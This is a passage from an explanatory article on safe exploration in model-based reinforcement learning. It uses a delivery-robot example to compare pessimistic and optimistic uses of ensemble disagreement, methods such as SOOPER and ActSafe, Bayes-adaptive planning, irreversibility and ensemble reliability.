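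The practical version trains an ensemble of world models instead of keeping a list of safe policies. It adds a multiple of the models' disagreement to the predicted cost, just as MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward. A policy qualifies as safe if its total predicted cost stays within the budget.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe on these problems, among others:

- On two small problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, Gaussian processes served as the model and the agent explored for ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no cost, while a version without pessimism broke the limits. ActSafe also ended up with a lower reward than the unsafe methods.
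- On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA and earned slightly less.
- On three of these tasks with rarer rewards, it clearly beat an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the budget once, on one of the tasks.

The image-based tests began with 200,000 steps, 4% of the training, in which the agent collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this to starting in a controlled setting. On a real robot, somebody would have to make those steps safe by other means.

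Restricting exploration can speed it up. On a version of the cart problem with rare rewards, ActSafe explored enough in a million steps, while an agent that sought uncertainty without any limit needed 1.25 million. The unrestricted agent was probably slower because it spent much of its time in unsafe regions that didn't matter for the task.

### When the fallback policy takes over

Wendl and colleagues object to the separate first phase because it trains a policy unrelated to the task, and the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until the phase ends. Their method, SOOPER, pursues reward and expands the safe set at the same time. The designers obtain a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or recorded data, and it takes over where the agent's own choice might be unsafe. This resembles handing control to a person, except that the fallback policy is always available.

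At each step the agent proposes an action. It may carry out the action only if

cost so far + predicted further cost + λ × disagreement < d

The second and third terms describe what would happen if the agent took the proposed action now and followed the fallback policy from then on. The disagreement is summed along that path. The full formula also discounts later steps, but this example omits the discount.

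Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. Its models predict a further cost of 3, their disagreement is 2 and the penalty weight λ is 2. The total is

4 + 3 + 2 × 2 = 11

so the fallback policy acts instead. Later, new data halve the disagreement to 1. The total in the same situation is then 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the robot may go ahead. The average prediction of 3 hasn't changed, and only the allowance for error has shrunk. If the robot had already incurred a cost of 5.5 by that point, the total would be 10.5 and the fallback policy would act again. An action can therefore be permissible early in an episode and not later.

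Every action that passes the test leaves enough of the budget for the fallback policy to finish the episode, at least on average. The agent only needs to be able to stop following its plan at any point and still meet the budget, so it doesn't need to show that the whole plan is safe.

Unlike RAZER's safety cost, SOOPER's penalty also applies near unfamiliar stairs that nobody has marked as forbidden. The penalty disappears once the models' predictions about the stairs agree, and the test will then allow falls if the cost function doesn't count them.

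### Imagined rollouts that stop at the limit

The same disagreement earns a bonus when the agent plans. SOOPER trains its policy on imagined rollouts, and each step in them earns

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) × disagreement

The first weight encourages the agent to look for higher reward, and the second encourages it to collect data that enlarge the safe set, even where it expects little reward.

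A rollout ends at the first action that would bring in the fallback policy. The agent then receives a single final reward, the lowest amount that the fallback policy would earn from there under any plausible model. If this reward is 20, the agent learns to take a route worth 30 if it can find one that passes every test, but to let the fallback policy take over if its best alternative is worth 15. The agent earns no bonus after the rollout ends, so it gains nothing from disagreement beyond the limit.

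Because the safety limit is part of the imagined environment, the policy can train with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate constraint. The agent can try dangerous actions repeatedly in imagined rollouts, since each attempt only ends the rollout. In the real environment, the agent records its own steps and those of the fallback policy, and uses both to improve the models.

### The two theorems

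Both of SOOPER's guarantees depend on these assumptions:

1. The noise in the environment is independent from step to step and follows a bell curve.
2. Dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits, and the dynamics belong to a mathematical class with a known limit on their complexity.
3. The model is calibrated, so that with high probability the true dynamics lie within its stated margins everywhere and in every episode. Neural ensembles may not meet this condition.
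4. The fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. The assumption also limits its further cost from every state, not just from the starting ones.

The first theorem states that an agent that follows the test meets its budget in every episode, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requires a penalty weight of

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

where C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the model, n is the number of dimensions of the state, β scales the model's margins and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. A disagreement of 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost, more than half of a budget of 10. An agent with this weight would rely on its fallback policy until its models were extremely accurate.

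The second theorem limits the regret over N episodes, counting the reward lost to the fallback policy. The best safe policy serves as the comparison, and its expected cost must be at least slightly below the budget. Regret grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the largest amount of information that the agent could gain about the dynamics from the data it collects. The proof splits the loss into two parts. One arises because the agent hasn't yet found the best policy in its imagined world, and the other because the test would interrupt even the best policy while the models are uncertain. Both parts shrink with the model's uncertainty, and the bonus is large enough to cover them.

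The average loss per episode falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. That holds for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows roughly like a power of the logarithm of N, but the bound may be useless for rougher ones. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy, while SOOPER's also limits how much reward the agent loses during learning, which matters if the robot has to make deliveries in that time.

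### Simulations, ablations and a race car

The deep-learning version of SOOPER measures disagreement as the standard deviation of predictions across an ensemble of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment, for example in pole length or motor strength. They then let SOOPER and three other methods continue learning in the test environment on five tasks, including walking, navigation and driving, with five runs each.

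SOOPER met its budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any other method that also met the budget. In a further navigation test, which used a fallback policy trained with a version of MOPO on two million recorded steps, SOOPER again stayed within the budget and earned the highest reward. Wendl and colleagues estimated costs by averaging 128 episodes, so some individual episodes may have exceeded the budget.

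The appendix contains tests that change one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Imagined rollouts continue past the limit | Costs stay high on two tasks, and the agent gets no signal that it relies on the fallback policy |
| A hand-written braking rule replaces the learned fallback policy | The robot stays within the budget but learns more slowly |
| The agent's own policy starts from scratch | It fails to learn the task in 200 episodes |
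| Higher penalty weight | The budget holds more reliably, with somewhat less reward |
| Much lower or higher exploration bonus | Regret rises in both directions |
| Random disturbances of up to 0.25 added to actions between −1 and 1 | The budget still holds, without a drop in performance |

The second and third tests used a navigation task with a goal half the size of the one used to train the fallback policy. They show that the fallback policy provides a competent starting point as well as safety, which probably accounts for part of SOOPER's lead over methods that only restrain the agent. Wendl and colleagues also started SOOPER from three fallback policies with different degrees of caution, and it reached about the same performance from each.

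The last test used a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres and received a new control signal 60 times a second. The fallback policy came from a simulator. After training, the car earned about twice as much reward as that policy, averaged over five random seeds, and met the constraint throughout. In a second trial, the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while meeting the constraint.

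This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the delays and irregularities of a real car don't match the assumptions of the theorems. The stakes were still low. The penalty for a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so it was small for a gentle touch, and a small car that hits a tyre can usually drive on.

### What a safe start requires

All the guarantees assume that the designers already have a safe policy. Bura and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since even an agent's first action can't be guaranteed safe without some knowledge of the environment. DOPE also requires the designers to know how far this baseline policy stays below the safety limit. Its regret bound gets worse as that margin shrinks, because the agent has less room to experiment. In the experiments, though, less cautious baselines led to slightly lower regret, perhaps because they earned more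 reward while the agent still depended on them.

For the delivery robot, a safe policy might be to drive slowly along two corridors that people have checked. Such a policy is fairly easy to find in a building, but much harder to find for a walking robot, which can fall over before it has learned to stand. Designers can get a safe policy from a simulator only if they know roughly how far the simulator is from reality, and from recorded data only if somebody collected the data safely. Assuming that a safe policy is available moves part of the safety problem to an earlier stage, where people can supervise the robot more closely.

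### Safe policies that stay out of reach

Expanding the safe set from a safe start can also leave good policies out of reach. Suppose the robot would be safe at 1.8 metres per second, but at speeds between 1.2 and 1.6 it shakes so badly that it exceeds its budget. A safe set that grows outwards from 1 stops at 1.2, and the robot never learns that 1.8 is safe. A roof terrace may also be harmless and full of parcels, but if the only route crosses a walkway that one plausible model predicts will collapse, the robot can't go there to find out. ActSafe's theorem accounts for this by comparing the agent only with policies that the safe set can grow to include.

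SOOPER's second theorem seems to avoid the problem, since it compares the agent with the best of all safe policies. Its assumptions about the fallback policy probably explain the difference. That policy must choose its actions at random from a bell curve that covers every possible action, so it might try anything, including the first step onto the walkway. It must also meet the budget under every plausible model. If one wrong action at the top of the stairs does 1,000 units of damage, a 1% chance of taking it uses up a budget of 10. These assumptions therefore fit environments where a single bad action does limited damage, and closed regions are a less serious problem there anyway.

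A person can open such a region, for example by steering the robot across the walkway once. The agent can't do this by itself, and its disagreement bonus won't help if every path to the useful data fails the test.

### Optimistic cost estimates

Designers who find pessimism too restrictive can reverse the second sign as well, which makes the cost estimate optimistic. A policy is then allowed if at least one plausible model predicts that it will stay within the budget. In the budget example, the agent would subtract the allowance for error instead of adding it, get 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, and go ahead at once. In the table of routes, it would take the stairs, because one of the five ensemble members predicts a cost of 1 there.

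OptCMDP works this way. It is an earlier algorithm for small problems, which Bura and colleagues included in their comparison. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, it never rules out a safe policy for lack of data. On the media player, its regret slowed to square-root growth sooner than that of any other method they compared, and it didn't need a baseline policy or a long cautious start.

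OptCMDP is not safe during learning, because the agent discovers that a policy exceeds the cost budget by using it. The total excess over the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks. In both of Bura and colleagues' test problems, OptCMDP went well over the budget, while the cautious algorithms never exceeded it.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. On the media player, it measures use of the fast connection, and overuse in the first episodes wastes some capacity. If it counts a robot's falls down the stairs, a fall in the first episode can damage the robot, and a low average cost in later episodes doesn't undo that damage. The constrained problem in the LAMBDA paper allows several costs, each with its own budget, so a designer could use optimistic estimates for energy and wear and pessimistic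 ones for falls. The robot would then sometimes use too much power while it learned, but it would still take a route only if the pessimistic estimate of falls was within budget.

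## Whether mistakes can be undone and what is learned can be used

A robot should seek or avoid disagreement depending on whether it can recover from a bad outcome and still use what it learned. A delivery robot that uses too much power today can use less tomorrow, but it may never make another delivery if it falls down the stairs. An ideal agent would account for both recovery and the later use of what it learns by planning over its own future learning, and would need neither an exploration bonus nor a disagreement penalty.

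### Planning over future learning

A Bayesian agent's belief b is the full set of probabilities that it assigns to the possible models of the world at a given moment. An ordinary planner predicts the state that each action leads to, while a Bayes-adaptive planner also predicts the belief that the agent will hold when it gets there. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the resulting value as

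V(s, b) = highest value over actions a of [reward(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′, b′)]

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after seeing it.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the basement door is open. A plan to look at the door covers two possibilities. The robot may find it open and take the shortcut, or find it shut and turn back. The benefit of looking shows up as ordinary reward in the first case, so the designers don't have to add an exploration bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its present state if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its observations add. Watching a noisy television may teach the agent a lot, but that information has no value if it can't lead to more reward.

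The agent doesn't need a penalty to guard against overestimated plans either, as long as its prior (the beliefs it starts with) is accurate. An agent that knows how noisy a single delivery record is won't rank a route first because of one lucky trip. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the planner's actions as the best course for a Bayesian agent given its prior, so a wrong prior can lead to a wrong plan.

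### The same belief in three situations

Suppose a known route gives a reward of 1 per round for T rounds. An unfamiliar route gives either 2 per round, with probability 0.4, or −1 per round, and one trip reveals which. The unfamiliar route's average reward is only 0.2 per round, so an agent that ignored what it could learn would never try it.

If the robot can switch back after a bad trip, trying the route once yields

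0.4 × 2T + 0.6 × (−1 + T − 1) = 1.4T − 1.2

on average. The known route yields T, so trying pays when T exceeds 3. If a bad outcome ends all later reward, trying yields

0.4 × 2T + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.8T − 0.6

which is below T at every horizon. Finally, a mentor might reveal the truth for a price q before the robot sets out. Asking then yields 1.4T − q, whether or not the robot could have recovered from a bad trip.

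| Rounds left | Known route | Try, with a way back | Try, with no way back | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 − q |
| 10 | 10 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 14 − q |
| 100 | 100 | 138.8 | 79.4 | 140 − q |

When the robot can switch back, asking about the new route is better than trying it whenever q is below 1.2. This is the average loss from trying it, since the robot has a 0.6 probability of earning −1 instead of 1 for one round. When the robot can't switch back, asking is better than simply taking the known route whenever q is below 0.4T, which is 4 with ten rounds left. Asking may therefore be worthwhile even when the robot should never try the new route without asking.

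The earlier shortcut calculation could produce only a positive λ, but this one can produce either sign. A planner that looks only one round ahead would need an adjustment to the unfamiliar route's average payoff of 0.2 to make the same choices. If the robot can switch back, the adjustment is +0.4(T − 1), because with probability 0.4 it earns an extra 1 in every later round. If it can't, the adjustment is

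0.4(T − 1) − 0.6(T − 1) = −0.2(T − 1)

because with probability 0.6 it loses the 1 that it would have earned in each later round. With ten rounds left, the adjustments are +3.6 and −1.8. The standard deviation of the payoff is 1.47 in both cases, so λ would have to be about +2.4 in one and −1.2 in the other. The robot learns the same thing from the trip, but without a way back it can't use bad news. A longer horizon makes both adjustments larger.

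Trying the unfamiliar route can be worthwhile even when a loss would be permanent. If the route were good with probability 0.6, trying it with no way back would yield 1.2T − 0.4 on average, which is more than T when T exceeds 2.

Recovery can also be uncertain. Suppose the route is good with probability 0.4, as before, and the robot gets back from a bad trip with probability r. With ten rounds left, trying the route is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.48, and with a hundred rounds left, only if r is above about 0.35. If r is a third or less, trying it is not worthwhile however many rounds are left.

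### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed to find the best behaviour eventually. The value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value attainable from its current situation. This standard is modest in one respect, because a robot that is broken at the bottom of the stairs still meets it if no policy could do better from there.

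Under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its capacity to act.

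The result relies on these assumptions:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes environments that change over time and never restart.
2. In the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, which would take near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

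An event counts as accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable kind of situation in which some fixed policy would have at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event within a set number of steps.

To see how the proof works, suppose the robot drives at the stairs nine times and then never again. Some computable environment matches the real one until the tenth attempt, then pays maximal reward forever. Everything the robot has observed fits that environment too. If the robot never made the tenth attempt, it would always fall short of the best value there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in every environment. It must therefore try a tenth time and, by the same argument, an eleventh. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

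Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time. They also show that three existing asymptotically optimal agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven Assumption. One of these agents seeks information whenever the expected gain is above a slowly falling threshold.

The theorem doesn't specify when its result takes effect, so a robot might finish its working life before then. It doesn't cover agents whose designers rule out some environments in advance, such as those in which a tenth fall brings endless reward. It also doesn't show that every agent with a disagreement bonus will destroy itself. An ensemble's bonus can fade after a few visits, and an agent with such a bonus usually has no guarantee of optimality in all computable environments.

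An agent with a weaker aim than asymptotic optimality can stop exploring. In an example adapted from Cohen and colleagues, a corridor gives the robot a reward of 0.5 a step, while a lift gives nothing while broken and 1 a step once somebody has repaired it. The robot assigns a 25% probability to the lift already working and 50% to it never working. With γ at 0.9, trying the lift once at the start raises the robot's average discounted reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the robot tries the lift at step 100 and fails, the probability that the lift will never work rises to 99%, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. A Bayes-optimal robot then stops trying, so if somebody repairs the lift at step 200, the robot never finds out. This robot is not asymptotically optimal, but it can also leave a dangerous action untried. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and propose matching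 a mentor's performance as a safer aim.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Most guarantees for exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They restrict the agent to policies from which it can return home. If the experiment stops at a random moment, there must be a return policy such that

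probability of getting home, averaged over the agent's belief ≥ δ

where the designers choose the safety level δ.

A single return policy has to meet this condition in all the models. Suppose that in one model the way home is behind the left door and a shaft is behind the right, and in another model they are swapped. Both models contain a way home, but the robot doesn't know which door to take, so going to the doors would be unsafe.

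Averaging the models into one can hide the danger. Suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked. The averaged model gives each push a 50% chance of opening it, so ten pushes seem almost certain to work, although the true chance is still 50%. An agent that plans its return with the mean of an ensemble can overestimate its chance of getting back in the same way.

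Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the average model and subtract a penalty for uncertain moves from the probability of return. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent believes it works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 at p = 0.9 and zero when the agent is certain. The agent then maximises reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to a constraint on this cautious estimate of its probability of return. Uncertainty can therefore raise the exploration bonus while lowering the estimated probability of return, and designers don't have to assign a negative reward to every harm.

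Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured how much the entropy of its beliefs about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
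| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 98% requirement only in the average model did just as badly. The return requirement therefore improved exploration, although a looser requirement worked better than a strict one. The figures come from one map, and a 70% requirement may allow a 30% chance of losing the rover. In random grid worlds, the return requirement also increased the share of the map the agent explored. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains similar guarantees with less computation.

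Requiring a robot to be able to return does not prevent all harm, because a delivery robot can run over somebody's foot and still drive home. The requirement can also be too strict, because it rules out a one-way move to a better building.

### Waiting while others learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a related choice, whether to develop wild land when nobody can undo the development and its benefits are uncertain. If people will know more later, preserving the land now has extra value because they can still develop it once they know. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument applies even to a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

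The unfamiliar route can illustrate this. Suppose it is good with probability 0.6, a bad outcome is final and ten rounds remain. Trying it now yields 11.6 on average and avoiding it yields 10, so trying seems right. But if a report on the route will arrive after one round, waiting yields

1 + 9 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 15.4

Without the report, waiting one round and then trying the route yields 11.4. The report therefore makes waiting worth 4 more.

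Whether waiting helps depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use the term "independent learning" for Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. A penalty that keeps the robot off a route preserves an option while a mentor, a building survey or another robot gathers data about it. If nobody is gathering data, waiting just wastes a round, because the robot can learn about the route only by taking it.

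Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop land gradually. Robots often have such intermediate choices. Putting one wheel on a ramp may reveal how slippery the ramp is while the robot can still back off.

### Policies that learn after training

The case for a penalty is strongest when a robot is trained offline, but even then the robot observes what happens once it starts work. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the robot's policy should use those observations. An adaptive policy chooses actions based on the history of the episode, whereas most offline methods learn a policy that depends only on the current state.

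Ghosh and colleagues prove that the difference can be very large. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach an exit in as few steps as possible. The exit is n steps away, equally likely to be on the left or the right. An adaptive policy goes right and turns back if it finds no exit, which takes 2n steps on average. A policy that depends only on position has no memory, so however pessimistic it is, it can't take into account that the robot has already checked the right end. To reach both ends it has to mix left and right moves at random, which takes at least n²/2 steps on average. With n = 100, that is at least 5,000 steps instead of 200.

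Their method, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and gives each member a weight. The weights start out equal, and after every step the agent updates them:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−squared prediction error)

If two members start with equal weights and have squared errors of 0.1 and 2.1, their new weights are 88% and 12%. The policy takes these weights as an input and maximises the weighted average of the value functions. It has trained on many combinations of weights, so it can change its behaviour during an episode without further training.

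In the first experiment, an agent had 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck showed which one. The agent had learned from a limited set of photographs, so it misread some new ones. A fixed policy that misread the photograph could push at the same locked door until time ran out. APE-V tried another door, and had the highest success rate of the methods compared. It often succeeded even when only one of its five value functions had matched the photograph to the right door.

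A conservative policy, which subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its average value, did worse than a single value function. It often stopped before trying any door. In one case, one member gave its highest value to moving right and another to moving up, while both gave staying put a neutral value. The penalty for disagreement made staying put score highest, although staying put could never get the agent out.

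Ghosh and colleagues then tested APE-V on image-based mazes that the agent had not seen in training:

| Training mazes | No ensemble | Conservative ensemble | APE-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 79% |

APE-V gained little on the D4RL robot benchmark, averaging 81.1 over the five datasets that Ghosh and colleagues highlight, compared with 80.0 for a strong pessimistic method. They suggest that these datasets don't leave the agent with clearly different hypotheses to choose between. For this test, the members of APE-V's ensemble were pessimistic to different degrees, so adapting meant choosing how much pessimism to apply. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed degree of pessimism, but not against pessimism altogether. In the room and the mazes, a wrong attempt only wasted time, so these tests don't show how an adaptive policy would behave where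 a mistake can't be undone.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares bandit agents trained with and without a penalty for ensemble disagreement. The data covered only one of two actions, which had an average reward of 0.5, and the ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the other action. With a large enough penalty, the agent chose the known action in all 100 rounds. With no penalty (λ = 0) and a memory of earlier rounds, the agent tried the unknown action briefly and then settled on whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unknown action was worse and much more when it was better. It explored without a bonus because it had trained across the whole ensemble, in which the unknown action was sometimes good.

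In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that if a policy will go on learning, training should keep useful but uncertain actions available to it. They add that designers can still make such a policy risk-averse.

### Why designers use a signed weight instead

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning takes too much computation for most problems, because it has to account for every belief the agent might come to hold. With ten actions and five possible outcomes for each, there are about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 steps. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites a proof that finding the best policy over all beliefs is PSPACE-complete even for a finite horizon. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

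Planners can approximate the calculation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a planner that samples possible futures instead of listing them all, and reaches the Bayes-optimal policy in the limit of infinitely many samples. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) measure how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather enough information to remove the agent's uncertainty. They use this measure to make exact planning more efficient, but exact planning remains intractable. Their practical method is approximate and groups similar beliefs together.

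Ni, Derman and colleagues applied the approach to larger problems with an algorithm called NEUBAY, which has no disagreement penalty. Without one, the agent overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions, so they used longer imagined rollouts. If the discount factor is 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a five-step rollout still has 95% of its weight, but after 256 steps it has less than 8%, and predicted rewards make up the rest. Because the model's errors accumulate over a long rollout, NEUBAY ends the rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, which restores some caution about where to trust the model.

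NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods across 33 datasets and beat the best previous results on seven of them. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. This fits the bandit result, since an agent gains most from testing unfamiliar actions when the recorded ones are poor.

A signed λ replaces these calculations with one number. According to *BAMDP Shaping*, exploration bonuses are popular because they stand in for the value of information, which common algorithms don't account for by themselves. A negative λ can similarly stand in for future reward that a mistake would destroy. But the ensemble's disagreement doesn't measure the time left or the chance of recovery, so the designers have to account for both when they choose λ. If a robot can back out of a storeroom but can't climb back up the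 stairs, a single λ for the whole building will be wrong somewhere.

### Evidence that recovery is possible

The most direct evidence comes from robots that got out of the bad situation and then worked as well as before. A few such cases may be enough when the stakes are low. If the recovery rate were 55% or less, the chance of five robots out of five recovering would be at most about 5%, and the robot in the example above needed a rate of only 48% with ten rounds left. When a failure would do much more damage, even a hundred recoveries without a failure are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

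An agent can also judge whether a move is reversible by looking for the reverse move in its data. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an estimator that predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If a robot often goes from the lobby to the storeroom and comes back about as often, the move is probably reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises such estimators because they miss routes back that take longer than the fixed stretch of time they consider, and because one threshold rarely suits a whole environment. It replaces them with an estimate that the agent updates as it acts, and designers can adjust how many steps the estimate covers.

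If a log contains no return trips, returning may be impossible, or perhaps nobody tried. Resets can make an irreversible mistake look reversible. When a simulator puts a crashed robot back at the start, the next record shows a working robot there, although the robot didn't get there by itself. Designers need to label such resets, or the agent may learn that crashing is a quick way to return to the start.

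Before a first visit, the best available evidence may be physical, such as whether the robot would meet a wall or an edge. A fall can be recoverable if someone will carry the robot back upstairs and the fall doesn't break it. If each rescue cancels the reward from five rounds on the known route, trying the unfamiliar route yields 1.4T − 4.2 over T remaining rounds. Trying it is then worthwhile when more than 10.5 rounds remain, instead of 3.

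The robot must also keep what it learns. If its memory resets every evening and nobody saves its logs, T is only the number of trips left that day, so a trial in the last hour is rarely worthwhile, even if the robot can recover completely. If the designers share the logs with a hundred other robots, T also includes those robots' trips, and they can all learn from one robot's reversible mistake, which can make it worthwhile.

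## Whether one ensemble can be trusted in both uses

Even a robot that can recover from its mistakes and keep what it learns relies on its ensemble to show where it lacks knowledge. Disagreement is too high when the members' average prediction is more accurate than their spread suggests, and too low when it is less accurate. The sign of the disagreement weight λ determines the consequences of such an error and whether the robot discovers it.

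### Four cases of error

| | Disagreement too high | Disagreement too low |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | The robot wastes a visit, and the new data lower the disagreement | The robot leaves the place unexplored |
| Penalty | The robot avoids a safe place and collects no data there | The robot enters a dangerous place without warning |

With a bonus, overestimated disagreement sends the robot to a storeroom that its models already predict well. The trip wastes time, but the bonus then fades. The other three errors don't reliably correct themselves. If all five members wrongly agree about an unexplored side corridor, the robot gets no bonus for going there and never collects the data that would correct them. If a penalty keeps the robot out of the storeroom, the members continue to disagree about it. If they wrongly agree that a ramp is safe, the penalty doesn't stop the robot from driving down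 it. The robot can learn from the fall only if it survives, and an offline agent can't learn from it because its training has already ended.

A wasted visit corrects the error only if it does no harm and the disagreement falls reasonably quickly afterwards. Randomness can slow that decline, as with the noisy television. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) found that when several agents learn together, noisy regions increasingly dominate the ensemble's variance, and using that variance to guide exploration lowered the agents' reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the problem arises when some states are noisier than others.

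### How optimisation selects the errors

An agent encounters these errors more often than it would by chance because it uses disagreement to choose its plans. An agent that maximises a bonus favours plans whose disagreement the ensemble overestimates, and one that minimises a penalty favours plans whose disagreement the ensemble underestimates.

Chance alone can make a small ensemble's disagreement a poor estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the predictions that fit the data form a bell curve, and the five members are independent draws from it. Their standard deviation, calculated with a divisor of four, will be less than half the true spread about 9% of the time and more than one and a half times the true spread about 6% of the time. If a planner compares 20 plans with the same true spread and independent errors, at least one plan's standard deviation will be less than half the true spread in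 about 85% of cases, and at least one will be more than one and a half times the true spread in about 72%. If the plans are otherwise equal, a penalty on disagreement selects the plan that seems least uncertain, and a bonus selects the one that seems most uncertain.

With 20 members, the 9% falls below 0.1%. But adding members doesn't help with mistakes that they all share, and a planner can find those too. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes one source of shared mistakes in recurrent state-space models, the kind of world model that Dreamer uses. Long imagined rollouts tended to drift towards internal states that were common in the model's training data, so disagreement could fall along a rollout even as the predictions became less accurate. In tasks with frequent rewards, the rollouts may also have drifted towards states with high predicted reward. A robot imagining a trip to the basement might,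 after a few steps, predict something much like a corridor. The exploration bonus or caution penalty for the trip would then be too small.

### What each sign teaches the ensemble

The sign of λ also determines what data the ensemble trains on next. A robot given a bonus for disagreement collects the data that would resolve it, whereas a penalty keeps the robot away from those data. After a year, an exploring robot's ensemble may make fairly accurate predictions about the basement, while a cautious robot's ensemble has only come to agree more closely about the corridors.

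This also affects what designers can learn about the ensemble's reliability. If the cautious robot's predictions are accurate on every trip, the designers learn that agreement was a good sign in the corridors, but not whether the penalty on the storeroom was necessary, because the robot never went there. The exploring robot tests the places where its models disagree most, but it may rarely visit a corridor where they are all wrong in the same way.

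Comparing how well agents perform while learning doesn't settle which ensemble is better, because the agents' data differ along with their models. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) found that models with more accurate reward predictions generally performed better when all learned from the same fixed data. When the agents collected their own data, the effects of model accuracy and exploration were hard to separate. The paper speculates that some model error may help by making the agent explore optimistically and gather better data for later models.

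### Irrelevant disagreement and shared mistakes

Disagreement can accurately measure prediction error and still mislead the robot if it concerns something that doesn't affect value, such as how a curtain moves. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tested which errors matter by replacing parts of a world model's predictions with the true values. In six of 14 cases, one replacement led to better action choices than another despite leaving a larger total prediction error.

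The same paper reports that removing one term from the training loss of a world model called LeWM cut its prediction error by four orders of magnitude but lowered its success rate on every task. The model's internal features had collapsed, which made them easy to predict but nearly useless for planning. If an ensemble were trained to predict such features, its members' predictions would presumably agree almost everywhere.

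Smaller faults of this kind can occur in models whose features have not collapsed. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three copies of LeWM on the simulated cheetah. The models predicted roughly the right overall direction for how an action would change the features. But the part of the predicted change that corresponded to running speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Disagreement averaged over all the features could therefore be small even if the models were wrong about the part that matters for the task.

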